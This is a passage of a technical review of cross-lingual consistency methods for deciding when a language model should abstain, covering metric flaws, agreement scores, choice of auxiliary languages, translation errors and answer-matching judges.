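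The English gain depended on the auxiliary languages. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.7162 with the high-resource set, which included English, but 0.5558 and 0.4788 with the other two sets, both below its baseline. The headline figures also compare the best of fifteen combinations of model and language set with the best of five baselines, which favors the pipeline. With 200 questions, a baseline of 62% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points (own arithmetic). Duwal adds that results changed with the wording of the instructions, especially for Qwen.

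Duwal's work began as a short project in a study that compared research ideas from people with ideas from a language model. In that study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. They spent 103 hours on average, and Duwal was one of several who later developed their projects into paper submissions. The project's small scale explains its small samples and missing controls, and its results are best read as a first trial of the method.

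### What effective accuracy can hide

Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly. A system that always shows the model's answer has an effective accuracy of *a*. A perfect abstainer shows every right answer and withholds every wrong one, so its abstain accuracy is 1 and its coverage is *a*. Its effective accuracy is still *a*, so removing every error does not raise this metric.

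It can give credit for abstaining at random. If the system shows a randomly chosen share c of its answers, its effective accuracy is

$$E(c)=c\,\bigl[\,ca+(1-c)(1-a)\,\bigr]$$

The slope of this curve at c = 1 is 3a − 1, which is negative when a is below one third. In that case, withholding a few answers at random raises the score. Withholding 39% of answers at random could raise Gemma 2 27B's Bengali score from its baseline of 0.155 to 0.259, a 67% gain, without using any information about which answers are right (own arithmetic).

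The published results follow this threshold closely. The pipeline beat the same model's baseline in 57 of the 90 combinations of model, target language and auxiliary set. It did so in 44 of the 48 combinations where the baseline was below one third, and in 13 of the 42 where the baseline was higher (own arithmetic from Duwal's tables). This pattern is what one would expect if the metric produced many of the gains, but it doesn't prove that they are artifacts, because weak baselines also leave more room for real improvement.

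Random abstention can't explain all of the Bengali result, however. To find the most that abstention could contribute, imagine a system that always shows its right answers before any wrong ones. If it shows a share c that is at least as large as a, its only mistakes are the c − a wrong answers it shows, so

$$E=c\,\bigl(1-(c-a)\bigr)\ \le\ \left(\frac{1+a}{2}\right)^{2}$$

The maximum occurs at c = (1 + a)/2. An effective accuracy of 0.4195 requires a to be at least 0.295, so the pipeline selected the right answer to at least 29.5% of the Bengali questions, compared with 15.5% when Gemma answered directly in Bengali. Even perfect abstention on the direct answers could have scored at most 0.334. For English, the same calculation gives at least 69.3%, compared with 62% for direct answers (own arithmetic).

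At least part of both gains must therefore come from better answers. This fits a later finding by Diskind and colleagues that a vote across languages recovers facts the model misses in the language of the question. The Bengali gain may also reflect answers in a form that the similarity test could recognize.

The calculation doesn't show how much abstention helped. If the confidence score were useless, the selected answers would have to be right on about 42% of the questions to produce the same result. If the score were perfect, 29.5% would be enough, and the best strategy would be to show 65% of the answers, with 35 wrong ones for every 30 right ones (own arithmetic). A system tuned for effective accuracy can therefore show more wrong answers than right ones even when its confidence score separates them perfectly.

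Duwal's plots of accuracy against coverage (the share of questions answered) give better evidence. As the pipeline answered fewer questions, the answers it showed became more accurate, so its confidence score carried some information. To separate the effect of selecting an answer from the effect of abstaining, a study should report how often the selected answer is right with no abstention, and then how the error rate falls as coverage falls.

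### Simpler scores

MKA's score combines an embedding model, a bonus weight and a cutoff with no natural meaning. When answers are options, years or numbers, a program can just count matches. The table compares MKA's score with three simpler ones for six answers, again assuming that MKA's similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0.2 for different ones. The last column gives the probability of each split if the model guesses each answer independently from four options. All figures are this report's own calculations.

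| How the six answers split | MKA score | Majority share | Entropy | Share of pairs that match | Probability when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 5, 1 | 1.24 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.8% |
| 4, 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 4.4% |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 8.8% |
| 3, 3 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 2.9% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 35.2% |
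| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 26.4% |

**Majority share** is the number of languages in which the model gives the most common answer, divided by the number asked. It orders these splits exactly as MKA does, so the embeddings and the weight add nothing when matching is easy. It also makes the cutoff easy to understand, such as "answer if at least five of the six answers match".

The share of answers that agree still isn't the probability that the majority answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement with correctness within a single language. In an assignment for a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran models of the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, which has four-option science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question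 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

The rank correlation between majority share and correctness was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, and it was higher on AIME for every model and prompt. This is consistent with matching answers being stronger evidence of correctness when there are many possible answers, although the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty. Both test reasoning more than recall, so the error rates may not apply to factual questions.

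Ding also shuffled the options and found that their positions caused part of the agreement on GPQA. A check across languages can have the same problem. In Duwal's printed example, the options appear in the same order in all six languages, so a model that tends to pick the second option would seem consistent. A different order in each language would remove this effect, provided the program compares the text of the chosen options rather than their letters.

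**Entropy** uses the whole distribution of answers. The formula is the one given earlier for semantic entropy, with one group for each distinct answer. Entropy can mislead when there is only one answer per language. A 3–3 tie has lower entropy than a 4–1–1 split, so the tie looks more certain. Yet if we extend the earlier four-option example to six languages without shared errors, the model knows the answer in 53% of the 4–1–1 splits but only 8% of the ties (own arithmetic). Entropy is more useful with many samples per language, which let us estimate the probability of each answer.

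The program must first group free-text answers by meaning, but judgments about pairs of answers can contradict each other. A model may judge that "a river in Maharashtra" matches both "the Godavari" and "the Krishna", but that the two rivers don't match each other. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures entropy over alternative translations of ambiguous sentences, uses a clustering algorithm to turn such pairwise judgments into groups.

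**Average pairwise similarity** doesn't require grouping the answers, so it is convenient for long answers with varied wording. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) sampled several answers to cultural questions from Llama 3.1 8B in English and in a local language. They averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers within each language, treated the language with the higher average as the stronger one, and used its most central answer as training data for the other language.

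Training on answers chosen this way gave an average score of 58.9% on English questions, compared with 55.9% for randomly chosen answers. It made no difference on questions in local languages. The English result suggests that central answers in the more consistent language are right more often than random ones, but the experiment didn't test whether a low average identifies questions the model can't answer. The average also loses information about how the answers split. In the table, a 4–1–1 split and a 3–3 tie get the same value.

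### Letting a model judge whether answers match

Embedding similarity measures how closely two texts are related, but the decision to abstain depends on whether they make the same claim. "Founded in 1991" and "founded in 1992" are nearly the same text but conflict. A language model can compare the claims directly, and Duwal himself suggests using commercial models for a similar task, comparing answers with the reference.

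Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, used this approach with rewordings in one language. Their method has the model answer k rewordings of a question n times each, and then asks a language model whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. If P₀ is the original pair and P_ij the i-th answer to the j-th rewording, the score is

$$Z=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}C(P_0,P_{ij})$$

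where C is 0 if the pairs are equivalent and 1 if they aren't. A high score therefore means disagreement. Replacing the rewordings with translations turns this into a check across languages.

Zhang and colleagues compare question-answer pairs, rather than answers alone, because the same answer can take opposite forms. "No" in reply to "Is 3691 a prime number?" agrees with "yes" in reply to "Can 3691 be divided by a number other than 1 and itself?" Translation can create similar cases. In Japanese, "yes" in reply to a negative question usually confirms the negative, while an English speaker would say "no". A program that compares only the translated answers would wrongly report a conflict.

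*SAC3*'s score also differs from MKA's in that it compares every answer with the original one, which the user would see, while MKA uses the most central answer, which can come from any language. *SAC3* measures whether other languages support the model's own answer and leaves that answer unchanged, so any benefit comes from abstention alone. MKA can also correct the answer, which makes the effects of correction and abstention harder to separate.

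Some evidence suggests that models can judge short answers in many languages. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged whether answers were correct and matched human labels on 90.3% of items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.75 to 0.83 across languages. Kappa between human annotators was somewhat higher, at 0.80 to 0.92. However, GPT-4.1 had a reference answer, and comparing two answers that may both be wrong could be harder.

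A judge that is right 90% of the time can still cause many false conflicts if the rule requires all the answers to agree. Suppose six answers all mean the same and the judge compares one of them with the other five. If its errors are independent, it will accept all five comparisons only 59% of the time. If it compares all fifteen pairs, that falls to 21% (own arithmetic). A rule that tolerates one or two reported conflicts is safer with an imperfect judge. No judge is needed when a program can match the answers exactly, as with years or multiple-choice options.

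### Agreement scores in later work

Studies from 2026 have scored agreement between languages more carefully than MKA did, but mostly to improve answers or to train models. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) samples 32 answers per language to each mathematics problem. For each language, it measures how often each of the model's answers appears in the other languages and takes the highest frequency.

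Applied to the target language, this score would show how much support its answers have in the other languages. It could also be combined with agreement within the target language. If 30 of 32 English answers are "Krishna" but that answer is rare in the other languages, the model may be repeating an error in English. The study used Qwen 2.5 7B and tested training, not abstention. Even after training, answers agreed more within a language than between languages.

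Ahmad and colleagues object to symmetric agreement scores because a model that gives the same wrong answer in two languages gets a perfect score. They instead measure how often the model is right in another language when it is right in English. This is a better way to evaluate a model, but it requires the correct answers, so a system deciding whether to abstain on a new question has to rely on symmetric agreement or on support for one chosen answer.

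Choosing the most common answer also works less well when a model can access a fact in only a few languages. Diskind and colleagues compared this majority voting with a rule that also considers answers given in only a minority of languages. On facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, majority voting gained 17.6 points over direct answers and the minority-aware rule gained 17.4. On facts from articles that exist in only one language, majority voting gained 15.3 points and the minority-aware rule gained 16.0.

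These differences are small compared with the gains both rules missed. On the single-language facts, picking the right answer whenever any attempt produced it would have gained more than 44 points, while the best method gained about 21. When only one or two languages produce the right answer, agreement on it is low, so MKA would either abstain or show a wrong answer.

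## Choosing the languages and how many to use

An auxiliary language is useful when the model's answers in it match its right answers in the target language and differ from its wrong ones. In languages that are close to the target or have a lot of training text, the model usually repeats its right answers, but it may also repeat its mistakes. In distant or low-resource languages, its mistakes are more independent of those in the target language, but it makes more of them.

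Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in the target language, and the system shows an answer only if the model gives the same one in an auxiliary language. The table compares two hypothetical auxiliary languages, with figures calculated for this report.

| | Close language | Distant language |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a right answer | 90% | 50% |
| Confirms a wrong answer | 45% | 10% |
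| Right answers shown | 54 | 30 |
| Wrong answers shown | 18 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the answers shown | 75% | 88% |
| Abstain accuracy | 76% | 66% |

The close language has the better abstain accuracy, but the distant one might suit a service where mistakes are very harmful, because its agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right. An answer in the distant language is five times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one, compared with twice as likely for the close language. Disagreement is stronger evidence of a wrong answer when it comes from the close language.

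### Do close languages share mistakes?

Models give matching answers more often in similar languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found this for reasoning models such as R1-Qwen-32B on translated exam questions, with high agreement among English, German and French. But models tend to be accurate in these languages, and two right answers always match, so the high agreement doesn't show that models make the same mistakes in them.

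*SWORD* (2026) measured how much a model's right answers overlapped between two languages by dividing the number of statements it got right in both by the number it got right in at least one. The Qwen3 models had a visible cluster of Western languages, which the study attributes to lower accuracy in Asian languages. Accuracy alone can produce such a cluster, because if errors were independent, two languages with 90% accuracy would score 0.82 and two with 60% would score 0.43 (own arithmetic). Gemini 2.5 Flash had only weak clusters, so closeness between languages may matter less for models that are accurate in every language.

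Adding languages can expose mistakes that a model makes in two languages. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), 11,401 pairs of answers in English and another language matched, and 225 (2%) were wrong even though the model answered the same question correctly in at least two other languages. The count excludes mistakes that the model makes in every language, which no choice of languages would catch.

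### Which related languages?

The fullest test of language choice comes from the three-language feedback procedure of Feng and colleagues. They took descriptions of each language from a database called Lang2vec, which has six kinds of attributes: syntax, geography, phonology, language family, sound inventory and a combined set of features. Each kind a gives language ℓ a vector, and the distance between two languages is

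$$\operatorname{dist}(\ell,\ell')=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{a}\frac{v_\ell^a\cdot v_{\ell'}^a}{\lVert v_\ell^a\rVert\,\lVert v_{\ell'}^a\rVert}$$

The procedure picks the three languages with the smallest distance. However, the printed formula for distance is an average cosine similarity, so minimizing it would pick the least similar languages. The published lists suggest that the code picked similar languages instead: Hindi, Telugu and Nepali for Bengali, and Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada for Tamil.

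Other choices look like errors. Chinese is matched with Arabic, Slovak and Danish, while Slovak is matched with Chinese, Arabic and Danish instead of a Slavic language. When the choice depends on language family alone, Chinese, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hungarian are all matched with English, Russian and German, the first three languages in the researchers' list. The program probably found no related languages and took the first ones on the list.

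Feng and colleagues compared the default mix with other ways of choosing languages, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on translated exam questions. These are the abstain accuracies:

| How the feedback languages were chosen | High-resource targets | Low-resource targets |
|---|---|---|
| Shared culture | 0.643 | 0.532 |
| Phonology | 0.650 | 0.502 |
| Language family | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| Geography | 0.659 | 0.471 |
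| Default mix of six attributes | 0.641 | 0.443 |
| ChatGPT's own suggestions | 0.632 | 0.436 |
| Most distant languages | 0.629 | 0.418 |
| One set of feedback, translated into related languages | 0.579 | 0.373 |

For high-resource targets, scores differ little between the ways of choosing languages. When Feng and colleagues repeated their procedure three times, scores had a standard deviation of 0.023 in high-resource languages and 0.009 in low-resource ones. Most of the low-resource differences are too large to be explained by this variation. Even so, the default mix did worse than chance (0.5), and shared culture did only slightly better.

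Feng and colleagues conclude that culture is a driving factor. But under their cultural groups, taken from the World Values Survey, Tamil, Marathi and Kannada all get feedback in the same three languages: Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Arabic and Hindi are mid-resource languages, while in the default mix Tamil and Kannada get feedback only in low-resource languages. The improvement may therefore come from better feedback in languages with more training text.

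The phonology result is also hard to interpret because, for Tamil, that setting gave feedback in Chinese, Italian and Dutch. ChatGPT, by contrast, suggested linguistically sensible languages, such as Maithili, Bhojpuri and Awadhi for Nepali, but these often had very little training text, and they scored below the default. The amount of text can't fully explain the low scores, because the most distant languages also scored below the default, and for Indian languages these probably include some European languages with plenty of text.

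Translating the same feedback into different related languages gave the lowest score. This suggests that the benefit comes from having the model judge the answer afresh in each language, although translation errors may also have lowered the score.

### Related or random languages?

Related languages did better than random ones in the main experiments of Feng and colleagues. On the exam questions in low-resource languages, Aya-13B's abstain accuracy was 0.635 with related languages and 0.583 with random ones, and GPT-4's was 0.678 and 0.631. Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify how the three paragraphs of feedback related to one another. Random languages produced more unrelated paragraphs, while related languages produced more conflicting ones. Abstain accuracy was highest when the paragraphs conflicted.

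*CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the procedure, gave a similar result. Sun and colleagues had a model give feedback several times in each language and took a vote over the resulting verdicts. When the feedback seemed to have little effect, they took the vote over verdicts made without it. On commonsense questions in eight languages, related languages scored 0.754 with GPT-4o and random ones 0.722. With Aya-13B, the scores were 0.612 and 0.570. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because Sun and colleagues used 100 held-out questions to find the best related languages for each target language but didn't tune the random choice.

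Choosing languages at random did best in a different task, though the differences were small. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B judge whether a proposed answer was correct in several languages and reconsider when its verdicts conflicted. On questions about cause and effect, accuracy was 63.4% with random languages, 63.2% with low-resource languages, and about 62% with high-resource languages, languages from the same family, or languages from different families. These results give no reason to expect related languages to help in every system.

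### Language sets for comparing answers

Duwal's pipeline allows another test. He used three sets of six auxiliary languages:

- **High-resource:** English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese.
- **Mid-resource:** Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.
- **Low-resource:** Telugu, Nepali, Maithili, Bhojpuri, Yoruba and Zulu.

The table gives the effective accuracy for each target language, averaged over his five models (own arithmetic).

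| Target language | Low-resource set | Mid-resource set | High-resource set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.384 | 0.451 | 0.569 |
| Indonesian | 0.361 | 0.413 | 0.444 |
| Japanese | 0.335 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| Swahili | 0.283 | 0.301 | 0.294 |
| Bengali | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.360 |
| Yoruba | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.254 |

The choice of language set mattered most for English, but the high-resource set includes English, so the model could answer the original question without translation. This gives that set an advantage unrelated to checking across languages. A set that includes the target language isn't always the best one, though. Indonesian is in the mid-resource set but did better with the high-resource set.

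For Bengali, the choice of set hardly mattered. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.420, 0.403 and 0.397 with the three sets, and differences this small could easily be due to chance with 200 questions. The low-resource set includes several languages from the same region as Bengali, such as Maithili, so their closeness to Bengali may have offset the models' weaker knowledge of them. Alternatively, errors in translating the Bengali questions may have limited the scores of all three sets equally.

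### How many languages

Feng and colleagues varied the number of feedback paragraphs from one to five, using Aya-13B and random languages on the exam questions. Abstain accuracy in low-resource languages was 0.469, 0.496, 0.583, 0.500 and 0.500. It peaked at three paragraphs and then fell to chance level, although they describe this as saturation at three. In mid-resource languages, accuracy stayed between 0.544 and 0.556.

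The peak at three paragraphs may be partly luck, since the random draw for that number may have included better languages. Repeating the draw several times for each number would test this. The main experiments also used three paragraphs, so their 0.583 for random languages may be unusually high.

Fu and Lu found a more gradual pattern in their judging task. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of languages. The increase to four languages gave the largest gain, 2.3 points, while those to five, eight and ten added less than 0.6 points each. Sun and colleagues instead varied how many times the model repeated its feedback in each language, and found that going from one to five repetitions made little difference.

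When a system compares separate answers, the best number depends on how much disagreement it tolerates. Take the earlier four-option example, in which the model knows 60% of the questions and gives the same wrong answer in every language on 30% of the rest. If the rule requires every language to agree, adding languages soon stops helping (own arithmetic):

| Languages, all of which must agree | Coverage | Share of answered questions that are known |
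|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 72% |
| 3 | 57% | 76% |
| 4 | 52% | 76% |
| 5 | 48% | 75% |
| 6 | 44% | 73% |

If all the languages must agree, each one added after the first three or four mostly removes questions that the model knows. Requiring only four of six languages to agree works better than requiring unanimity among any number of them. The model then answers 75% of the questions and knows 78% of those it answers (own arithmetic). More languages can therefore help if the rule allows some disagreement.

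But a vote across languages can also do much worse than the ordinary judge, which is the same model giving its verdict without comparing languages. In Fu and Lu's experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, a simple majority vote scored 49.0% on the cause-and-effect questions, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary judge. On knowledge questions the vote did slightly better, with 57.1% against 56.2%. The weaker languages may have outvoted the stronger ones on the cause-and-effect questions, and the handling of ties could also matter.

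### Can one language decide for the others?

To save computation, a system might decide in English whether to abstain and apply that decision to every language. Feng and colleagues tested this with Aya-13B. On exam questions in low-resource languages, this approach had an abstain accuracy of 0.390, compared with 0.635 when the model used feedback in related languages.

They also compared the decisions their feedback procedure made on the same questions across groups of three target languages. The procedure abstained in at least two of the three languages in 74.5% of cases for a group of related languages and 48.1% for an unrelated group. The figures were 70.5% for three high-resource languages and 48.4% for three low-resource ones.

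These overlaps depend heavily on how often the system abstains. If it abstained independently in each of three languages, the overlap would be close to 74.5% at an abstention rate of about two-thirds, and close to 48% at a rate slightly below half (own arithmetic). The related languages may therefore overlap more simply because the system abstained more often in them.

Feng and colleagues also report how often the model made the same decision, to answer or to abstain, in all three languages. It did so on 23.1% of questions for the related group and 20.9% for the unrelated group, a much smaller difference. If the model abstains equally often in each language, even independent decisions will match in all three at least 25% of the time (own arithmetic). The gap is wider between high-resource languages (32.1%) and low-resource ones (16.2%). This is some evidence that decisions carry over between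 high-resource languages, but little evidence that they carry over between related ones.

### Using a second model for feedback

Changing the model that writes the feedback may help more than changing the languages. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the exam questions and Aya-13B write the feedback. Average abstain accuracy in low-resource languages rose to 0.715, from 0.678 when GPT-4 wrote its own feedback. Accuracy rose in six of the seven languages and fell slightly in Marathi. The largest gain was in Telugu, from 0.636 to 0.735.

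Replacing GPT-4 with Aya-13B to write the feedback often made results worse in high-resource languages. German fell from 0.852 to 0.788, although Vietnamese rose from 0.555 to 0.668. Aya-13B may write better feedback than GPT-4 in low-resource languages, or it may just make different mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found when they compared two models in one language. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A newer general model may also write better feedback in Telugu than GPT-4 did in 2024, so a small multilingual model may no longer help.

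### A procedure for a new system

None of these results gives a set of languages that a developer can safely copy. A small experiment on the model and questions in actual use is a better guide:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble what users will ask, preferably written in the target language. Include local questions, and divide everything into a selection set and a test set.
2. Choose about ten candidate languages. Include the target, English, some close relatives, some distant languages with plenty of text, and languages spoken in the places users ask about. For example, Hindi may help with a Hebrew question about an Indian organization, even though the languages aren't close.
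3. Run the model on the selection set in every candidate language and save the answers. For each language, calculate how often it confirms the target's right answers and how often it repeats the wrong ones. Drop languages where the two rates are similar.
4. Start with the most useful language and add others one at a time, comparing error rates at the same coverage. Try rules that allow one or two languages to disagree, and stop when another language brings no clear improvement. Include random sets of the same size as a control.
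5. Fix the languages, the rule and the cutoff, then run the system once on the test set. Report coverage and the error rate among the answers shown, and repeat the procedure whenever the model changes.

A system that compares separate answers can reuse saved ones in step 4 without calling the model again. A feedback system can reuse its saved paragraphs, but it still has to call the model for a final decision on each combination of languages.

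The set of questions used to choose the languages needs to be fairly large. With 100 questions and a true abstain accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 5 points. If a developer tries four equally good language sets with independent errors, the one that scores best will look about 5 points better than it really is. If two language sets lead to different outcomes on 20% of questions, it takes about 320 questions for a 5-point difference between them to reach two standard errors. All these figures are my own calculations.

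## Disagreements that do not mean the model is ignorant

A model's answers can conflict even when the languages are well chosen and the model knows the fact. The translator may have changed the question, or the model may have misread it in one language. The program that compares the answers may have failed to recognize that two are equivalent, or the right answer may differ from country to country. Abstaining in these cases withholds right answers. Repeated sampling won't fix any of these problems, because it reduces only random variation.

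### Faulty translation

Suppose a user asks in English for the tallest crane in the world, meaning the bird. German has separate words for the bird and the machine, and a translator that picks the wrong one turns the question into one about construction equipment. The model may then name the sarus crane in English and a machine in German, answering each question correctly. Such translation errors become more likely as a system uses more languages. If a translator distorts 10% of questions in each of six languages, and the errors are independent, 47% of questions will have at least one distorted version (own arithmetic).

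Duwal suspected that translation was the reason his pipeline, MKA, did badly in Yoruba. The best Yoruba score fell by 24.6%, from 0.39 without the pipeline to 0.294 with it, while the best Swahili score rose by 20.1%. The spBLEU score measures, from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of word pieces a translation shares with a human one. His translation model, NLLB, scores 26.6 from Yoruba into English and 13.8 from English into Yoruba, compared with 48.1 and 37.9 for Swahili.

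Duwal says only that translation might explain the drop. Another possible explanation is his metric, effective accuracy, because a little random abstention raises it only when a model is right on less than a third of the questions. Aya Expanse 8B, which had the best baseline in both languages, was right on 39% in Yoruba and 28.5% in Swahili. Withholding 38% of its Yoruba answers at random would have lowered its score to 0.294, even with no translation errors (my calculation).

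Translation probably still caused some errors. When the pipeline used the high-resource languages and answered every question without abstaining, its accuracy in Yoruba was only about 20% in Duwal's plots, which is worse than guessing among four options. This suggests that some right answers became unrecognizable when translated back into Yoruba, the direction in which NLLB is weakest. But accuracy in Swahili was about as low despite much better translation scores, so translation quality alone doesn't explain the contrast between the two languages.

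For multiple-choice questions, a system can avoid translating answers back by matching each reply to the translated options in the same language and looking up the corresponding original option. Errors in translating the question can still cause disagreement, and for free-text answers, so can errors in translating the answers back.

The usual way to check the translation is to translate the question into the auxiliary language and back, then compare the result with the original. This doesn't require anyone who reads the auxiliary language, but it can mislead. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that errors in the two translations can cancel out, and that a good translation can come back garbled. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfect.

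Round-trip translation is better for rating translators than for judging individual sentences. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared round-trip scores for six versions of open models with user ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.94. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 in high-resource languages and below 50 in low-resource ones, and any score under 80 calls for human review. A developer can use such scores to decide which languages to drop. But an abstention system has to decide about one question at a time, and *INVAR-Agri* reports that round-trip scores for single sentences agree only weakly with human ratings.

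Two studies suggest how many errors a round trip misses. *AskQE* (2025) planted errors in translations, translated them back and had GPT-4 check whether each error was still visible. Between 10% and 13% were not, depending on the type of error. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used round trips to rank 3,000 English translations of Pali texts by risk. The riskiest fifth contained 67% of the major errors, but about three in four of its translations had no major error. The sample deliberately included many risky passages, so false alarms would probably be more common in ordinary text.

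If a question's meaning changes when it is translated into another language and back, that is a reason to translate it again, preferably with a different translation system, not a reason to abstain. If the model's answer changes with the new translation, the wording was at least part of the problem. If every translation fails this round-trip check, the system should leave that language out of the comparison.

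### Misreading the question

A model can also misunderstand a correct question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the small model Qwen3-4B was given a Swahili arithmetic problem about oranges. It wrote "This is confusing" in its reasoning, ignored the condition that one orange was bad, and got the answer wrong.

To find out how often this happens, Kang and colleagues put a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. On easy mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29.3% to 88.0%, and its average over ten languages from 81.1% to 91.9%. The model could evidently do the mathematics once it had the question in English.

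They then looked for signs of misreading that a system could detect without the translation. They counted a question as misread if the model got it wrong without the translation but right with it, and as understood if the model got it right without the translation. They left out questions that it got wrong both ways. The model probably got some of the "misread" questions wrong by chance, because it sampled its answers at random and might have succeeded on a second try.

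The best detector of misread questions tested on Qwen3-4B was a small neural network, trained on labelled examples, that reads the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. On the mathematics problems, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on misread questions and its accuracy on understood ones) was 85.5%. Using the model's average token probability gave 77.8%, and having GPT-4.1 mini read the reasoning gave 71.7%. Asking Qwen3-4B whether it had understood gave 61.6%, which was worse than the 66.2% from guessing at random based only on how often the model misread questions in each language.

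Detection was harder on science and technology exam questions, where the same kind of detector reached 77.3% for Qwen3-4B and 60.1% for the larger open model gpt-oss-20b.

Kang and colleagues used the detector to decide which questions to translate into English, a method they call selective translation. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the translator.

| Questions | No translation | Selective translation | Share translated | Everything translated |
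|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, ten languages | 81.1 | 88.0 | 19.3 | 89.4 |
| Mathematics, Swahili | 29.3 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 85.3 |
| Mathematics, Telugu | 69.9 | 77.1 | 37.9 | 80.5 |
| Mathematics, Bengali | 83.2 | 86.7 | 26.1 | 90.4 |
| Science exams, ten languages | 72.7 | 74.3 | 20.8 | 76.5 |

Most of the average gain on the mathematics problems came from Swahili, where the method translated nearly every problem. The gain on exam questions was much smaller, and Kang and colleagues didn't test plain factual recall. A short question such as "Which river flows through Nashik?" has fewer conditions to overlook than a word problem, so misreading may matter less for factual recall.

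Misreading may also matter less for large models. Skorobogat and colleagues hand-sorted the errors of Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with almost sixty times as many parameters. On regional exam questions in Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of its errors came from gaps in knowledge rather than misunderstandings. When a large model's answers to a factual question differ between languages, misreading is probably not the main cause.

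A developer without access to a model's internals can still run a version of the test. When the answer in one language conflicts with the rest, the system can ask again in that language with the English wording added. If the answer changes, this suggests that the model misread the question. The new answer can clear up the conflict, but it shouldn't count as a full extra vote, because the model has now seen the English text and its answer is weaker evidence than an independent one.

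### Equivalent answers that fail to match

Two correct answers can look different after translation. A name may be spelled differently, such as "Chaikovski" for "Tchaikovsky". A Thai answer may give 1992 as 2535, because Thailand uses the Buddhist calendar. One answer may use miles and another kilometers, or one may say "India" and another "Maharashtra".

With sentence embeddings, a similarity cutoff strict enough to separate 1991 from 1992 may also treat two spellings of one name as different answers. *AskQE* tested embeddings on answers in different languages and found that, in every language pair, they were worse at telling critical translation errors from minor ones than translating back and comparing everything in English. Error rates for embedding cutoffs like Duwal's 0.8 and 0.85 are hard to find.

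There are more measurements for language models used as judges. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which reference answers a response contained, in twelve languages. The model also had to match "1 de Enero" and "January 1st" as the same date. People agreed with 92% of the 80 judgments they checked, with a margin of error of about 6 points by my calculation. The agreement rate isn't broken down by language, but it is close to the 90.3% that *Shared Doubt* found for GPT-4.1.

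*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the correct answers to the same tasks in many languages, so their verdicts should have been the same in every language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that agreement between languages in that study, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), averaged only about 0.3 for five judges and 25 languages. Agreement was lower in low-resource languages.

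A kappa of 0.3 can still mean high agreement. If a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers in each language, two languages will agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.3 means 87% agreement (own arithmetic). However, the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies in which judges agreed poorly with people in Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi and Odia. These studies cover many kinds of judgment, and deciding whether two short answers match is probably easier than most of them.

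Translating both answers into English first means the judge doesn't have to work in the harder language, but it adds translation errors. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) translated long English answers from a Llama model into ten languages and back, then had another model check how much of the information still matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. So 6% to 14% of the information failed to match, even though each answer was compared only with its own round-trip translation.

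For comparison, GPT-4o's English answers and its answers in thirty other languages scored 0.68 on average. Noise from translating and matching can't account for most of that gap, but ignorance doesn't have to either, because two long answers can both be right and mention different facts.

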